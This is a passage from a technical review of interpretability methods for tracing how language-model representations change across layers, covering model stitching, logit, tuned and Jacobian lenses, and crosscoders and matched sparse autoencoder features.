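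But the fit depends mostly on high-variance directions. A rotation R in 768 dimensions has 294,528 free parameters, and errors in directions where the vectors hardly vary add almost nothing to the distance. If a concept lies along such a direction, R could map it to the wrong direction even though the overall fit looks excellent.

### Joining two half-networks

Let f_(≤i) be the first i layers of one network and g_(>j) the layers after layer j of another. Stitching inserts a map T between them:

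stitched output = g_(>j)(T(f_(≤i)(x)))

T is usually affine, T(h) = Ah + b, so that it can't do much computation itself. Researchers keep both half-networks fixed and train only T, then compare the stitched network's performance with the receiving network's. The tuned lens is a stitch with only the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix on the receiving side.

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 to study whether image networks learn equivalent representations. In 2021, Csiszárik et al. and Bansal et al. independently used it to measure similarity. They found that networks trained on the same task in different ways could be stitched together with little loss, which suggested that successful networks represent their inputs in much the same way.

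There are two main ways to train T. Task loss matching adjusts it until the stitched network does as well as possible on the task. Direct matching minimises

‖T(f_(≤i)(x)) − g_(≤j)(x)‖

so that T reproduces the vectors the receiving layers normally get. Yom Din and colleagues' regression maps were stitches of the second kind, between two depths of one model. Training on the task seems the more natural choice if one cares about what a network does, but it turned out to have serious problems.

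### Stitches that succeed for the wrong reasons

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, trained 16 small image classifiers and stitched every layer of each into every layer of the others, training the stitching layers on the task. A layer could be stitched with high accuracy into almost any receiving layer at the same relative depth or earlier, though they had expected it to fit only its counterpart and perhaps a few neighbours. Stitches between untrained networks mostly failed, so T alone did not produce the high accuracy.

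A harmless explanation is that a late layer may have already computed the picture's class, and T only passes it on. But T might also produce vectors unlike any the receiving layers normally get, which happen to trigger the right answer. Hernandez and colleagues compared the stitched vectors with the expected ones and found a difference, but it was too small and inconsistent to settle the question.

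Balogh and Jelasity provided much better evidence for the second explanation. They trained ten convolutional ResNets and ten vision transformers, and stitched layers within and between these networks. The table shows how often each method rated the same layer within a network, or the corresponding layer of another network, as most similar.

| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Other network, ResNet | Other network, transformer |
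|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |
| PWCCA | 100% | 100% | 13% | 8% |
| Procrustes distance | 100% | 100% | 19% | 18% |
| Stitch trained on task | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Stitch trained by direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |

Three quarters of the transformer's layers scored as more similar to some other layer than to themselves on the task-trained measure. Small differences in accuracy may have decided many of these cases, since stitching distant layers together worked about as well as stitching a layer to itself. Balogh and Jelasity got more convincing evidence by training a detector for each layer to distinguish its normal vectors from abnormal ones. The detectors could usually distinguish the task-trained stitches' vectors from real ones, often perfectly. This was true even for some stitches between a layer and itself, where training had started from the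 identity map, a perfect solution. But when direct matching performed well, its vectors looked normal.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that two networks can be stitched together successfully even when they have little in common. They trained one network to recognise plain patches of colour and another to recognise handwritten digits in greyscale. With a stitch trained on the patches, the digit network's later layers sorted colours with 100% accuracy, although the patches contained no shapes. Stitching also worked with ten clusters of random noise. When they stitched a network trained on ordinary photographs into one trained on bird songs, just before the final classification step, the pair classified photographs with 88% accuracy, compared with the bird-song network's 78% on its own songs.

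They attribute this to the vectors being well clustered. If a network maps its inputs to ten tight clusters, an affine map can move each cluster to where the receiving network represents one of its own ten classes, regardless of what the clusters stand for.

One of their experiments used a single network, a digit classifier. They cut it at one layer, rejoined the two parts with a stitch, and trained the stitch to shift every label by one, so that a picture of a 7 was classified as an 8. This worked, especially in later layers. The resulting map is a good stitch if judged by task performance, but it sends each digit's representation to that of a different digit.

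Direct matching can also fail this way. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) stitched a classifier that relied on a coloured pixel revealing each picture's class into one that had learned from normal pictures. Direct matching gave the two a high similarity score in the deep layers. To fix this, they fit the stitch on artificial inputs that look like noise but produce almost the same vectors in the first network as real pictures do. If the second network relies on other cues, it generally responds to these inputs differently. With this method, the similarity of the two classifiers fell to chance.

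It is unclear whether a failed stitch shows that two layers are incompatible. Balogh and Jelasity consider task-trained stitching still suitable for showing this, since even such a lenient method couldn't join the layers. Smith and colleagues object that a failure may only mean that training didn't find a good map. Brown and colleagues' results support the objection. When they stitched small language models to themselves, where the identity map would have been a perfect stitch, some training penalty remained, and its size depended on the type of neuron.

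All the misleading successes described here come from image networks, mostly with ten classes. A language model chooses between tens of thousands of tokens at every position, so a stitch is less likely to succeed just by rearranging a few clusters. But a stitch trained on next-token prediction could still produce abnormal vectors that lead to good predictions.

### Stitching language models

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) joined a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. For each pair, they trained an affine map in each direction by direct matching, with a penalty that encouraged the maps to undo each other. The table gives the prediction loss on web text (lower is better).

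| Models | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe these losses as close to those of the original models and attribute the shortfall to the weaker model in each pair. That explanation fits only one of the six combinations, GPT-2 small into GPT-2 medium, which did about as well as GPT-2 small alone. The other five did worse than the smaller model in their pair. For Gemma 2B into 9B, the loss was 39% higher than the larger model's, which corresponds to a perplexity about two and a half times as high.

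The maps seem to lose little information. Translating the smaller model's vectors into the larger model's space and back raised the loss by less than 1%, although the penalty had trained the maps to make this round trip accurately. A linear map can evidently preserve nearly all the information in a vector and still produce one that the receiving layers can't fully use.

The translation often preserved individual features better than overall performance. Linear classifiers trained on vectors from Pythia 70M were about as accurate on translated vectors from Pythia 160M as classifiers trained directly on Pythia 160M. Directions that make Gemma 2B answer in a particular language worked well in the 9B model for some languages but badly for others.

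Chen and colleagues also translated weights, those of sparse autoencoders. Let U be the matrix that maps the smaller model's vectors up to the larger model, and D the matrix that maps them back down. A feature that the autoencoder detects with the vector k and writes with the vector v becomes

k' = Dᵀk and v' = Uv

in the larger model. This respects the rule from the previous section that reading and writing weights need different matrices, but it replaces the troublesome inverse with a second fitted map. They also left out the offset when translating single directions. The translated autoencoders were better than random ones but clearly worse than ones trained on the larger model. As a starting point for further training, they saved 30–50% of the computation needed to reach high accuracy on the Pythia pair.

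Dar and colleagues tried to do without training altogether, by going through the vocabulary. Their stitch turns a vector from model A into token scores with A's embedding matrix, then finds the vector in model B that best reproduces those scores:

h_B = (E_Bᵀ)⁺ E_Aᵀ h_A

where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse. They fed vectors from GPT-2 medium into the last three layers of a smaller GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews. In 3 of 11 runs this reached an accuracy of about 70%, where guessing would give 50%, but only with vectors from the top layers of GPT-2 medium. The other eight runs did no better than chance.

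The restriction to top layers may arise because only those layers represent information in a form that fits the embedding matrix, but early layers also lack much of the content a classifier needs. This kind of stitch can't correct for a change of basis between layers of a single model, because E_A and E_B are then the same matrix. The two factors cancel, and the formula reduces to h_B = h_A, which assumes that the layers already share a basis.

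### A stitch as a correction for weights

A stitch T fitted between layers l and m of one model would supply the direct map A_(l→m) that the previous section proposed inserting into virtual weights. Using T this way would be unsound if it was trained on the task. The digit classifier with shifted labels shows that such a map can do very well on its training objective and still assign every direction the wrong meaning.

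Direct matching is more defensible because it fits the map to the vectors that layer m receives. But the map still absorbs whatever the layers in between compute, and the method can't separate features that always occur together. The remedy proposed by Athanasiadis and colleagues would probably not help here. It exposes differences between two networks by using inputs that only one of them distinguishes. In a single model, layer m computes its vectors from those at layer l, so two inputs that produce the same vectors at layer l at every position must also produce the same vectors at layer m.

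Restricting the stitch to a rotation would be the most cautious option. A rotation can't delete a feature or add a new one without distorting others, so it is less able to imitate computation. It would also help to compare three options between the same two layers: leaving the vectors unchanged, applying the best rotation and applying the best affine map. If the rotation recovered most of the performance lost with unchanged vectors, that would be good evidence of basis drift in directions the model uses. If only the affine map did so, the change would more likely be rescaling, a shift in the average or new computation. Yom Din and colleagues compared untranslated vectors with general linear maps, but not with rotations.

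Even a stitch that passed this comparison would have been tested only on whole stream vectors, whereas a write column is a small change to one. To check T for a particular neuron, a researcher would have to add the neuron's write column v to the stream at layer l, run the layers in between, and see whether the change at layer m matches Av on a range of texts. Those changes are what the stitch was supposed to estimate, so a researcher who has measured them for every neuron of interest no longer needs the stitch.

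## Can averaged derivatives carry directions between layers?

The check at the end of the previous section was to add a write column to the stream and measure the resulting change at a later layer. A matrix called the Jacobian lets us estimate the effect of any small change without measuring each one separately. For a given text, it is the d × d derivative of the final layer's vector with respect to layer l's vector. Multiplying it by a small change at layer l gives the approximate change at the final layer.

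*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, averages these matrices over many texts to get one map per layer:

J_l = average of ∂h_(L,t') / ∂h_(l,t) over texts, positions t and positions t' ≥ t

JacobianLens(h_l) = W_U · Norm(J_l h_l)

The average covers effects on the current position and all later ones. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For this model they stopped at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the readouts noisier. Averaging over ten texts was enough to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens at recovering intermediate concepts.

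For effects at the same position, each text's Jacobian is the product (I + J_k) … (I + J_1) from the path expansion. If the later layers didn't respond to the change, every factor would be I, so the average would be I too. The logit lens is therefore the case J_l = I.

*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens ranks "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, then words like "legs" and "claws" at layer 25. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26.

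The lens also gives each token a direction at every layer that researchers can compare with weights. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes the score of token w as the inner product of h_l with the direction J_lᵀ Γ u_w, divided by a normalisation factor. Here u_w is the token's row of the unembedding matrix and Γ contains the gains of the final normalisation.

### Why a derivative is not a regression

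Regression also gives one matrix per layer, but it depends on which features occur together in text. In the earlier example, two features always had the same strength, so regression couldn't show which one the later layers used. A derivative can, because it measures the effect of changing one feature while the other stays fixed. This matters for interpreting weights because a write column may contain only one of the two features.

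According to an outside reviewer whom Anthropic invited to comment on the paper, a regression estimates what the model will probably represent at the final layer, given that it now represents "basketball". This estimate includes all the associations that later layers usually compute. The reviewer says a derivative instead measures what the model would become more likely to say if it represented "basketball" very slightly more strongly. A change that small rarely switches a neuron on or off, so it starts little new computation.

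For example, suppose a later neuron writes "Paris" with strength max(0, f + c − 1.5), where f is 1 if the text is about France and c is 1 if the next word should be a capital. Each is 1 in 10% of texts, independently of the other. The neuron is active in 1% of texts, so the average derivative with respect to f is 0.01. The regression slope is 0.05, because "Paris" has a strength of 0.5 in a tenth of the texts about France and 0 in all other texts. The average derivative therefore attributes a fifth as much of the "Paris" output to France as the slope does. With a threshold of 1.95 instead of 1.5, the average derivative would be larger than the slope.

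Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that the average Jacobian exactly equals the best regression slope if a layer's vectors follow a Gaussian distribution and fully determine the output. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that real activations are far from Gaussian, with a few coordinates orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The output also depends on other token positions. If the content at those positions correlates with the vector at this position, a regression attributes the effects of that content to this vector, while a derivative holds the content fixed.

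The difference seems to matter in practice. Gurnee and colleagues also built a "template lens" from ordinary correlations. For about 12,700 words, they averaged the stream vectors at points where the word was about to appear, then corrected for how the coordinates vary together. In the Gaussian case, the template lens should closely approximate the Jacobian lens. But in early layers it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

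A derivative still can't separate a change of basis from computation. If a later layer adds "Paris" in direct proportion to "France", J_l includes all of that addition, just as a regression would. J_l does improve on a regression by leaving out coincidental correlations and much of the computation that requires a neuron to switch on.

### What averaging removes

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) takes the derivative of a model's computation on a single text, treating certain parts of the computation as constants. The resulting linear map almost exactly reproduces the model's prediction for that text, in models as large as Llama 3.3 70B. But the map applies only to that text, whereas a weight vector isn't tied to any particular text.

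Averaging gives one map for all texts, but Ostrow and colleagues point out that it need not resemble the map for any of them. Suppose the later layers rotate a plane of the stream 60 degrees clockwise in half of all texts and 60 degrees anticlockwise in the rest. The average map, J_l, halves the length of every vector in the plane without turning it. Someone who looked only at J_l would wrongly conclude that there was no rotation.

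Ostrow and colleagues write the length of J_l v, for a unit direction v, as a product of three factors:

‖J_l v‖ = a(v) × ρ_lag(v) × ρ_context(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of the effect of a change along v. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent the effect is across later positions and across texts. In the example, a is 1 and ρ_context is 0.5. On held-out text in four open models, the leading directions of J_l had more consistent effects than random directions.

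The lens therefore corrects only for re-encoding that works similarly in most texts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) tries to relax this limit by sorting each layer's activations into eight clusters, averaging the Jacobians within each cluster and combining the results with learned weights. This could capture a re-encoding that happens only in computer code, for example. The method is less useful for interpreting weights, because a neuron's write column doesn't belong to any one cluster.

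The plain average may not be the best choice even for activations. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobians' total size. Using only the 10–20% of positions with the strongest effects made the lens significantly better at recovering intermediate concepts.

### How well the lens reads activations

In the comparison described earlier, the Jacobian lens recovered the known intermediate concepts best on all six sets of prompts. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step questions and associations, but substantial for translation, arithmetic, poetry and typing errors.

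Interventions provide better evidence, because a lens can decode information that the model never uses. In the removal test described earlier, the lens's directions had about twice the effect of the logit lens's. Gurnee and colleagues also swapped one concept for another. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the intended answer for 70% of 50 two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps using directions from the other two lenses succeeded substantially less often.

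Barez and colleagues go further, describing the logit lens and tuned lens as largely useless for interventions. That seems too strong, given the effect the logit lens's directions had without correction.

The lens predicts the next token poorly, which isn't a serious problem for interpreting intermediate steps but does make next-token accuracy the wrong test of whether the lens works.

A more serious limitation is that the Jacobian lens's output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the network. There, the tokens' directions all lie in a small part of the residual stream and are nearly perpendicular to the corresponding unembedding directions. Between about 38% and 58% of the way through the network, the average cosine between the tokens' directions and their unembedding directions rises from near zero to around 0.7, and the Jacobian lens starts to reveal concepts that the logit lens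 misses. If the remaining difference were entirely due to basis drift, a plain embedding-space reading would still capture about 70% of the signal where the cosine reaches 0.7. The two lenses agree closely only in the last several layers.

Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the early layers lack content that words could express or whether the lens misses it. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Yan and colleagues found that, in Qwen3-8B, the errors from treating the later layers as linear and from treating the activations as Gaussian both grow with distance from the final layer. The lens with modified derivatives mentioned earlier also showed readable content in early layers. Either way, the lens is least useful in the early layers, where embedding-space reading most needs improvement.

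### Attempts to replicate it

An independent attempt to replicate the lens on GPT-2 reportedly failed. The logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the replicated lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 layers in GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer, the two were nearly tied, with ranks of 221 and 220. Fitting on 150 texts instead of 30 made almost no difference. The implementation appears to be correct, since setting J_l to the identity I reproduced the logit lens exactly and the derivatives matched direct perturbations of the network.

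But this test measured next-token prediction, at which the original paper had also found the Jacobian lens worst. The replication's second test is more troubling, because it measured prediction of later tokens, and the lens is meant to capture effects on those. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the lens was also worse at predicting each of the five tokens after the next one, by 8 to 9 nats. In GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from 5.0 nats for the nearest of these tokens to 7.3 for the furthest. The experiment didn't test whether the lens recovers intermediate concepts, so it is weak evidence against the main claim. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2.

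Leaving out each text's first 32 positions improved the lens's typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to 400. The lens still did worse in every comparison, but the improvement shows how much a few unusual positions can distort the average.

Other attempts have succeeded. *The Jacobian lens*, a web tutorial, reports that its fitted lens beat the logit lens on all six sets of prompts. On the typing errors, for example, it scored 0.78 and the logit lens scored 0.43. The invited reviewer's team also reproduced several of the original findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 texts.

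The reviewer raised an objection that matters more for basis drift. A lens computed only from effects on the current position recovers intermediate concepts only slightly better than the logit lens. Most of the gain comes from including effects on later positions. "Basketball" is unlikely to follow "Michael Jordan" immediately but likely to appear soon afterwards, so counting later tokens makes the concept easier to detect. If the lens worked mainly by correcting a change of basis, the current-position version should have captured most of the improvement.

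The reviewer adds that the researchers found even this restricted version noticeably better than the logit lens in somewhat earlier layers. The scores may not reflect this, because a concept counts as recovered if it ranks highly at any layer, and many concepts remain in the stream until later layers, where the logit lens works well. The correction may therefore help, but by less than the headline comparison suggests.

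### Weights measured in a layer's own directions

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens's directions to study weights. They fed individual directions, scaled to length 1, into the next layer's MLP and divided the length of its output by the length for random directions. For the lens's directions, this gain was about 1 in the first third of the network, rose to about 10 in the middle layers, and fell again near the end. For the write columns of the previous layer's neurons, it stayed near 1 throughout.

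They found a similar pattern when they matched each neuron to the most similar direction in a pool that was half lens directions and half weights of neurons in adjacent layers. The share of neurons that matched a lens direction best was about 15% before the middle layers and 60–65% in the middle layers.

For attention heads, they measured how strongly a head's OV matrix amplifies the lens's directions and whether it preserves them, meaning that the direction for "France" comes out closer to "France" than to other tokens. They selected the 1% of middle-layer heads that did best on both measures. As a control, they applied one random rotation to all the directions and repeated the selection. The heads selected for the real directions scored clearly higher on both measures than those selected for the rotated ones.

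The rotated set has the same lengths and internal angles as the original, so the two sets would be identical under CKA and the other rotation-invariant scores in the previous section. But the weights respond very differently to the two sets, which is direct evidence that the middle layers' weights depend on which way the directions point, and that the lens finds some of the right directions.

Switching off the selected heads changed the lens's top tokens and the model's predictions more than switching off random heads from the same layers. At the most affected middle layers, 67% of the lens's top 25 tokens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% for random heads. The model's top next-token prediction changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

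These results suggest that weight analysis can find structure if it uses directions suited to each layer. But they don't show that the correction was necessary, because the controls didn't include the plain unembedding directions. Those directions have a cosine of around 0.7 with the lens's directions in the later middle layers, so they might also have shown high gains there.

The method itself also produces part of the MLP result. J_l includes the next layer's response, so lens directions already tilt toward directions that the next layer amplifies. Suppose the next MLP multiplies the horizontal coordinate by 9 and ignores the vertical one. With the skip connection, the layer multiplies the horizontal coordinate by 10 and leaves the vertical one unchanged. If later layers detect a token along (1, 1), its lens direction is (10, 1). The MLP's gain is 9.0 for the lens direction and 6.4 for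 (1, 1), only because of how we computed the lens direction.

Sparse autoencoder features offer a partial check, because they are trained without these derivatives. The MLPs most strongly amplified the features that the lens decodes into a few clear tokens. In the early part of the middle layers, they amplified the clearest of these features even more than they amplified the lens's own directions. The check isn't fully independent, because the lens determined which features counted as clear.

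### Corrected word lists

The lens can also translate weights into tokens. For a neuron's write column v, the corrected reading is the top tokens of W_U J_l v, which estimates the neuron's average total effect on current and later logits. The plain reading uses W_U v, which gives the neuron's direct effect on the current logits.

Gurnee and colleagues give several examples, mostly from transcoders. One feature's input weights decode to "water" in several languages and to common French words, and its output weights decode to "eau" and fragments beginning "ea". The feature evidently detects the concept of water in a French context and starts the French word for it. Another feature is active when the sum of two numbers ends in 95. Its input weights decode to numbers ending in 5 and numbers whose last two digits are near 95, and together these conditions pick out the right sums. The researchers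 checked this against the feature's activity on 10,000 addition problems. They chose these examples to illustrate the method, so the examples don't indicate how many components it can explain.

Read rows raise the problem described for the tuned lens. Multiplying them by J_l compares them with the tokens' lens directions but doesn't translate them. A token's lens direction is the direction in which a small change raises the token's score most, and the model may store the concept in a different direction. In the earlier example, the map doubles the horizontal coordinate and halves the vertical one. If a token's unembedding direction is (1, 1), its lens direction is (2, 0.5), but the vector that J_l maps to (1, 1) is (0.5, 2), about 62 degrees away. The swaps succeeded by writing lens directions into the stream, which suggests that the lens direction and the stored direction are often close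 enough in practice.

Like other embedding-space readings, the lens is limited by the model's vocabulary. "Photosynthesis", for example, has no single token, so at best the concept appears as the fragment "phot". The template lens handled longer words about as well as short ones, but it brings back the tendency to skip ahead.

The lens's directions also account for only a small part of the stream's variance. At any one position, about 25 of them are active, and they explain at most 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions would. They can still be important, because Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction's effect on J_l and its share of the variance can be completely unrelated. Gurnee and colleagues split the vectors for intermediate concepts into the lens's part and the rest. The lens's part typically had only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed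 the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the rest.

For someone reading weights, though, the low coverage is a limitation. At most about 15% of sparse autoencoder features both decoded clearly into tokens and did more than promote the next word. Many of the others tracked grammar or formatting. The matrix J_l also maps those directions to the final layer, but no tokens in the unembedding matrix describe them well.

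### Maps between two middle layers

Virtual weights need a map from layer l to layer m, whereas each lens maps to the final layer. Two lenses can be combined into J_m⁻¹ J_l, as with the tuned lens, but the result generally differs from the average derivative from l to m, because an average of products generally differs from the product of the averages. Suppose the layers between l and m double a feature in half of all texts and delete it in the other half, and the layers after m do the same in the same texts. The average effect is 1 from l to m and 1 from m to the end, but 2 from l to the end. J_m⁻¹ J_l then gives 2 for the effect from l to m, when the correct average is 1.

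The inverse would also magnify errors in any direction that J_m maps close to zero, which is probably most directions in early layers. Including later positions adds another problem, because J_l and J_m then mix what happens at one position with what attention carries to others.

A direct map avoids all three problems. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) defines the average Jacobian for any source layer and any target layer. Restricting it to effects at the same position gives a matrix J_(l→m), and the corrected virtual weight is

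W_in J_(l→m) W_out

For a single reading neuron, one backward pass per text gives the derivative of the neuron's input with respect to the stream at every earlier layer. Averaging these derivatives over the texts is enough to score all the earlier components, so the researcher doesn't need the whole matrix.

This map distinguishes features that always occur together, unlike the stitches in the previous section. It would also have handled the head in GELU-4L whose output later heads mostly erased, because the derivative includes the erasure. But like the translated virtual weight, it mixes the direct path with the average of all the same-position indirect paths.

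To trace a particular computation, Gurnee and colleagues build a graph whose nodes are the active lens directions at each layer. They compute the edges with derivatives across one layer at a time, which avoids long-distance maps and keeps the intermediate steps visible. For "(4+17)*2+7=", the graph contains nodes for 21, 42 and 49 in the right order. Swapping 21 for 63 makes the model much more likely to answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. However, most of the influence on the output passes through parts of the stream that the lens doesn't label, and the graph describes only one prompt.

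The average Jacobian also depends on the texts used to compute it, so a corrected virtual weight loses part of the advantage of reading weights alone. Suppose a model moves some information to a new direction only after a rare trigger phrase. A thousand ordinary texts will probably not contain the phrase, so the corrected weight would miss the connection, just as testing the model on those texts would.

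## Can sparse features learned across layers avoid the problem?

The maps in the last few sections apply one matrix to every direction at a layer. Researchers can instead look for individual features and track each one from layer to layer. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a stream vector h from a few features in a large dictionary:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

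The vector z lists how active each feature is, and σ sets most of its entries to zero. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which detects it, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which is its direction in the reconstruction ĥ. In one widely used set of dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, each dictionary has about 16,000 features for a 2,304-dimensional stream, with around 75 active at a time in most layers. A dictionary like this is usually trained on a single layer, so it doesn't show which features at one layer correspond to which features at another.

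### One dictionary for every layer

The simplest solution is to give every layer the same dictionary, as Lawson and colleagues did in the autoencoder described earlier. This assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer. Lawson and colleagues expected a feature to become active at some layer and stay active in later ones, because the skip connections preserve the outputs of earlier layers.

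Most features were active at many layers over 10 million tokens, but at only one layer on a single prompt. Lawson and colleagues treated each feature's activity as a distribution over layers and computed its variance. For example, a feature active at layer 3 for half of all tokens and at layer 9 for the rest has a variance of 9 over the corpus but 0 for any one token. In their models, the average feature's variance over the corpus was 54–88% of the variance for all features pooled together. The variance for a single token was about 1–10% of the feature's corpus variance.

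Drift could produce this pattern. In the two-dimensional stream from the first section, "up" stands for plural subjects in early layers and French in late ones, so a feature for "up" would be active at both depths but for different texts. New content could also produce this pattern. The autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest features of each vector, so an old feature can drop out as later layers write more, even if its direction never changes. Comparing the texts that activate a feature at different depths would help distinguish these explanations.

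Lawson and colleagues' version with the tuned lens's translators helps to test for drift. If drift were the main reason that features switched off, translation should have kept them on across more layers. On single prompts, features did spread over slightly more layers, but the corpus figure fell to 37–41%. The single-token figure is a share of the corpus variance, so some of its rise may come from that fall. Lawson and colleagues conclude that drift, perhaps together with the growing size of layer updates, is "a significant obstacle" to finding meaningful variables with sparse autoencoders. Because the correction helped so little, the experiment is fairly weak support for blaming drift, but the tuned lens is too imperfect to rule drift out.

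### A separate direction at every layer

Crosscoders drop the assumption of a common basis. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced this design, in which a feature has a single activation for all layers but a separate direction at each:

z = ReLU(Σ_l E_l h_l + b)

ĥ_l = D_l z + b_l

E_l and D_l are layer l's own encoder and decoder matrices, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Directions at two layers belong to the same feature if they are active on the same texts, however different the directions are.

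This can also make circuits much simpler. In one hypothetical example from Lindsey and colleagues, a model keeps two features in the stream for several layers and combines them into a third. Separate autoencoders would find 13 features, mostly copies of one another, while an ideal crosscoder would find three.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model and compared each feature's decoder directions across layers. The directions were much more stable than chance, but they drifted substantially even across layers where the feature remained strong. Some features kept a fairly stable direction in the layers where they were present, while others were present throughout the model but changed direction rapidly.

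*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compares, across layers, the steering directions that researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour. Most became nearly perpendicular to their versions at earlier layers as depth increased, though their relations to one another at each layer persisted. The exception was a direction whose versions 14–16 layers apart still had a cosine of about 0.4–0.5. By comparison, the earlier estimate for mathematical concepts would give 0.17 across 15 layers.

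Over shorter distances, directions can be much more stable. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) found features in adjacent layers with directions very similar to that of a feature in layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B. Adding the layer-28 feature's decoder vector to the residual stream in earlier layers also steered the model about as well as adding it at layer 28. The steering result is weaker evidence of a shared basis, because the skip connections would carry the added vector to layer 28 even if the basis had changed in between.

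Lindsey and colleagues also ran experiments that suggest one cause of drift. They trained a crosscoder on the residual stream before an MLP and on the MLP's output. For features present in both, the two directions were positively but rather weakly correlated. MLPs appear to relay many features without changing them much, but write them along a different direction.

This affects weight-based methods less than the change in direction suggests. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a layer copied content to the other axis. That rotated the content's direction by 45 degrees, but it made the virtual weight wrong only for neurons that read the copy.

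### Do crosscoders find features that span layers?

A crosscoder's decoder directions may not be a clean measurement of drift. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four models and asked how many layers each feature depends on. They scored this in two ways with the same formula:

coherence = (sum of the layers' contributions) / (largest contribution)

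The score is 1 if a single layer contributes everything and 8 if all eight contribute equally. In Pythia-410M, the average score was above 7 when a layer's contribution was measured by the length of its decoder vector. The average was only about 2 when the contribution was measured by how much the feature's activation changed after that layer alone was deleted from the crosscoder's input.

A typical feature detects something at one or two layers, and its decoder vectors for the other layers describe what those layers tend to contain when it is active. Like regression maps, these vectors probably include computation as well as re-encoding.

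Demou and colleagues tried to fix this by building every feature's directions from a smaller set of factors that all features and layers share, and by randomly hiding layers from the crosscoder during training. Together, these changes roughly doubled the second coherence score. The table shows how well individual features identified a text's category, such as its topic or language (average F1 score, where higher is better).

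| Model | Separate autoencoders | Standard crosscoder | Shared factors | Shared factors and hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

In three of the four models, standard crosscoders scored much lower on classification than separate autoencoders. Sharing factors more than made up the difference, but it didn't raise coherence by itself. Hiding layers raised coherence but lowered classification scores. The improvement in classification therefore doesn't come from features that depend on more layers.

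### Matching dictionaries after training

Researchers can also train a dictionary for each layer separately and match the features afterwards. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) proposed SAE Match, which pairs the features of two layers one to one to minimize the total squared distance between their weights. The matching step needs no data, but it requires a feature to have nearly the same direction in both layers, so it assumes that nearby layers share a basis.

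SAE Match corrects for the growth of residual stream vectors, one of the milder changes between layers. In its autoencoders, a feature is active only above a learned threshold, and thresholds rise as the vectors get longer. Multiplying each decoder vector by its feature's threshold puts the layers on a comparable scale, which improved the matches.

Balagansky and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 2B by asking a language model whether the descriptions of matched features meant the same thing. Almost none did in the first layers, but the share rose after layer 10. Beyond that layer, similarity declined gradually with the distance between layers and remained significant for about five layers. Chaining the matches between neighbouring layers worked over short distances but diverged from direct matching over longer ones.

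The dictionaries may be partly responsible for the failure in early layers, which looks like evidence of drift. The average number of active features jumped between 59 and 141 across the first five layers, so neighbouring dictionaries split up the stream differently. Matched features predicted the next layer significantly better when the dictionaries had more similar numbers of active features. Balagansky and colleagues also suggest that early features may each respond to several unrelated things, which would make their descriptions hard to compare.

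As a further test, they skipped a layer and used the matched features to predict its output. After layer 10, this reduced the model's performance only slightly. However, passing on the previous layer's reconstruction worked at least as well, so the test mainly confirms that one layer changes the residual stream very little.

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to trace where features come from. For each feature in a layer's output, they found the most similar decoder vector in each of the previous layer's stream, the MLP output and the attention output. A close match only in the previous stream suggests that the feature already existed, while a close match only in the MLP or attention output suggests that it is new. Because they considered direct matching over long distances too difficult,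 they chained matches between neighbouring layers.

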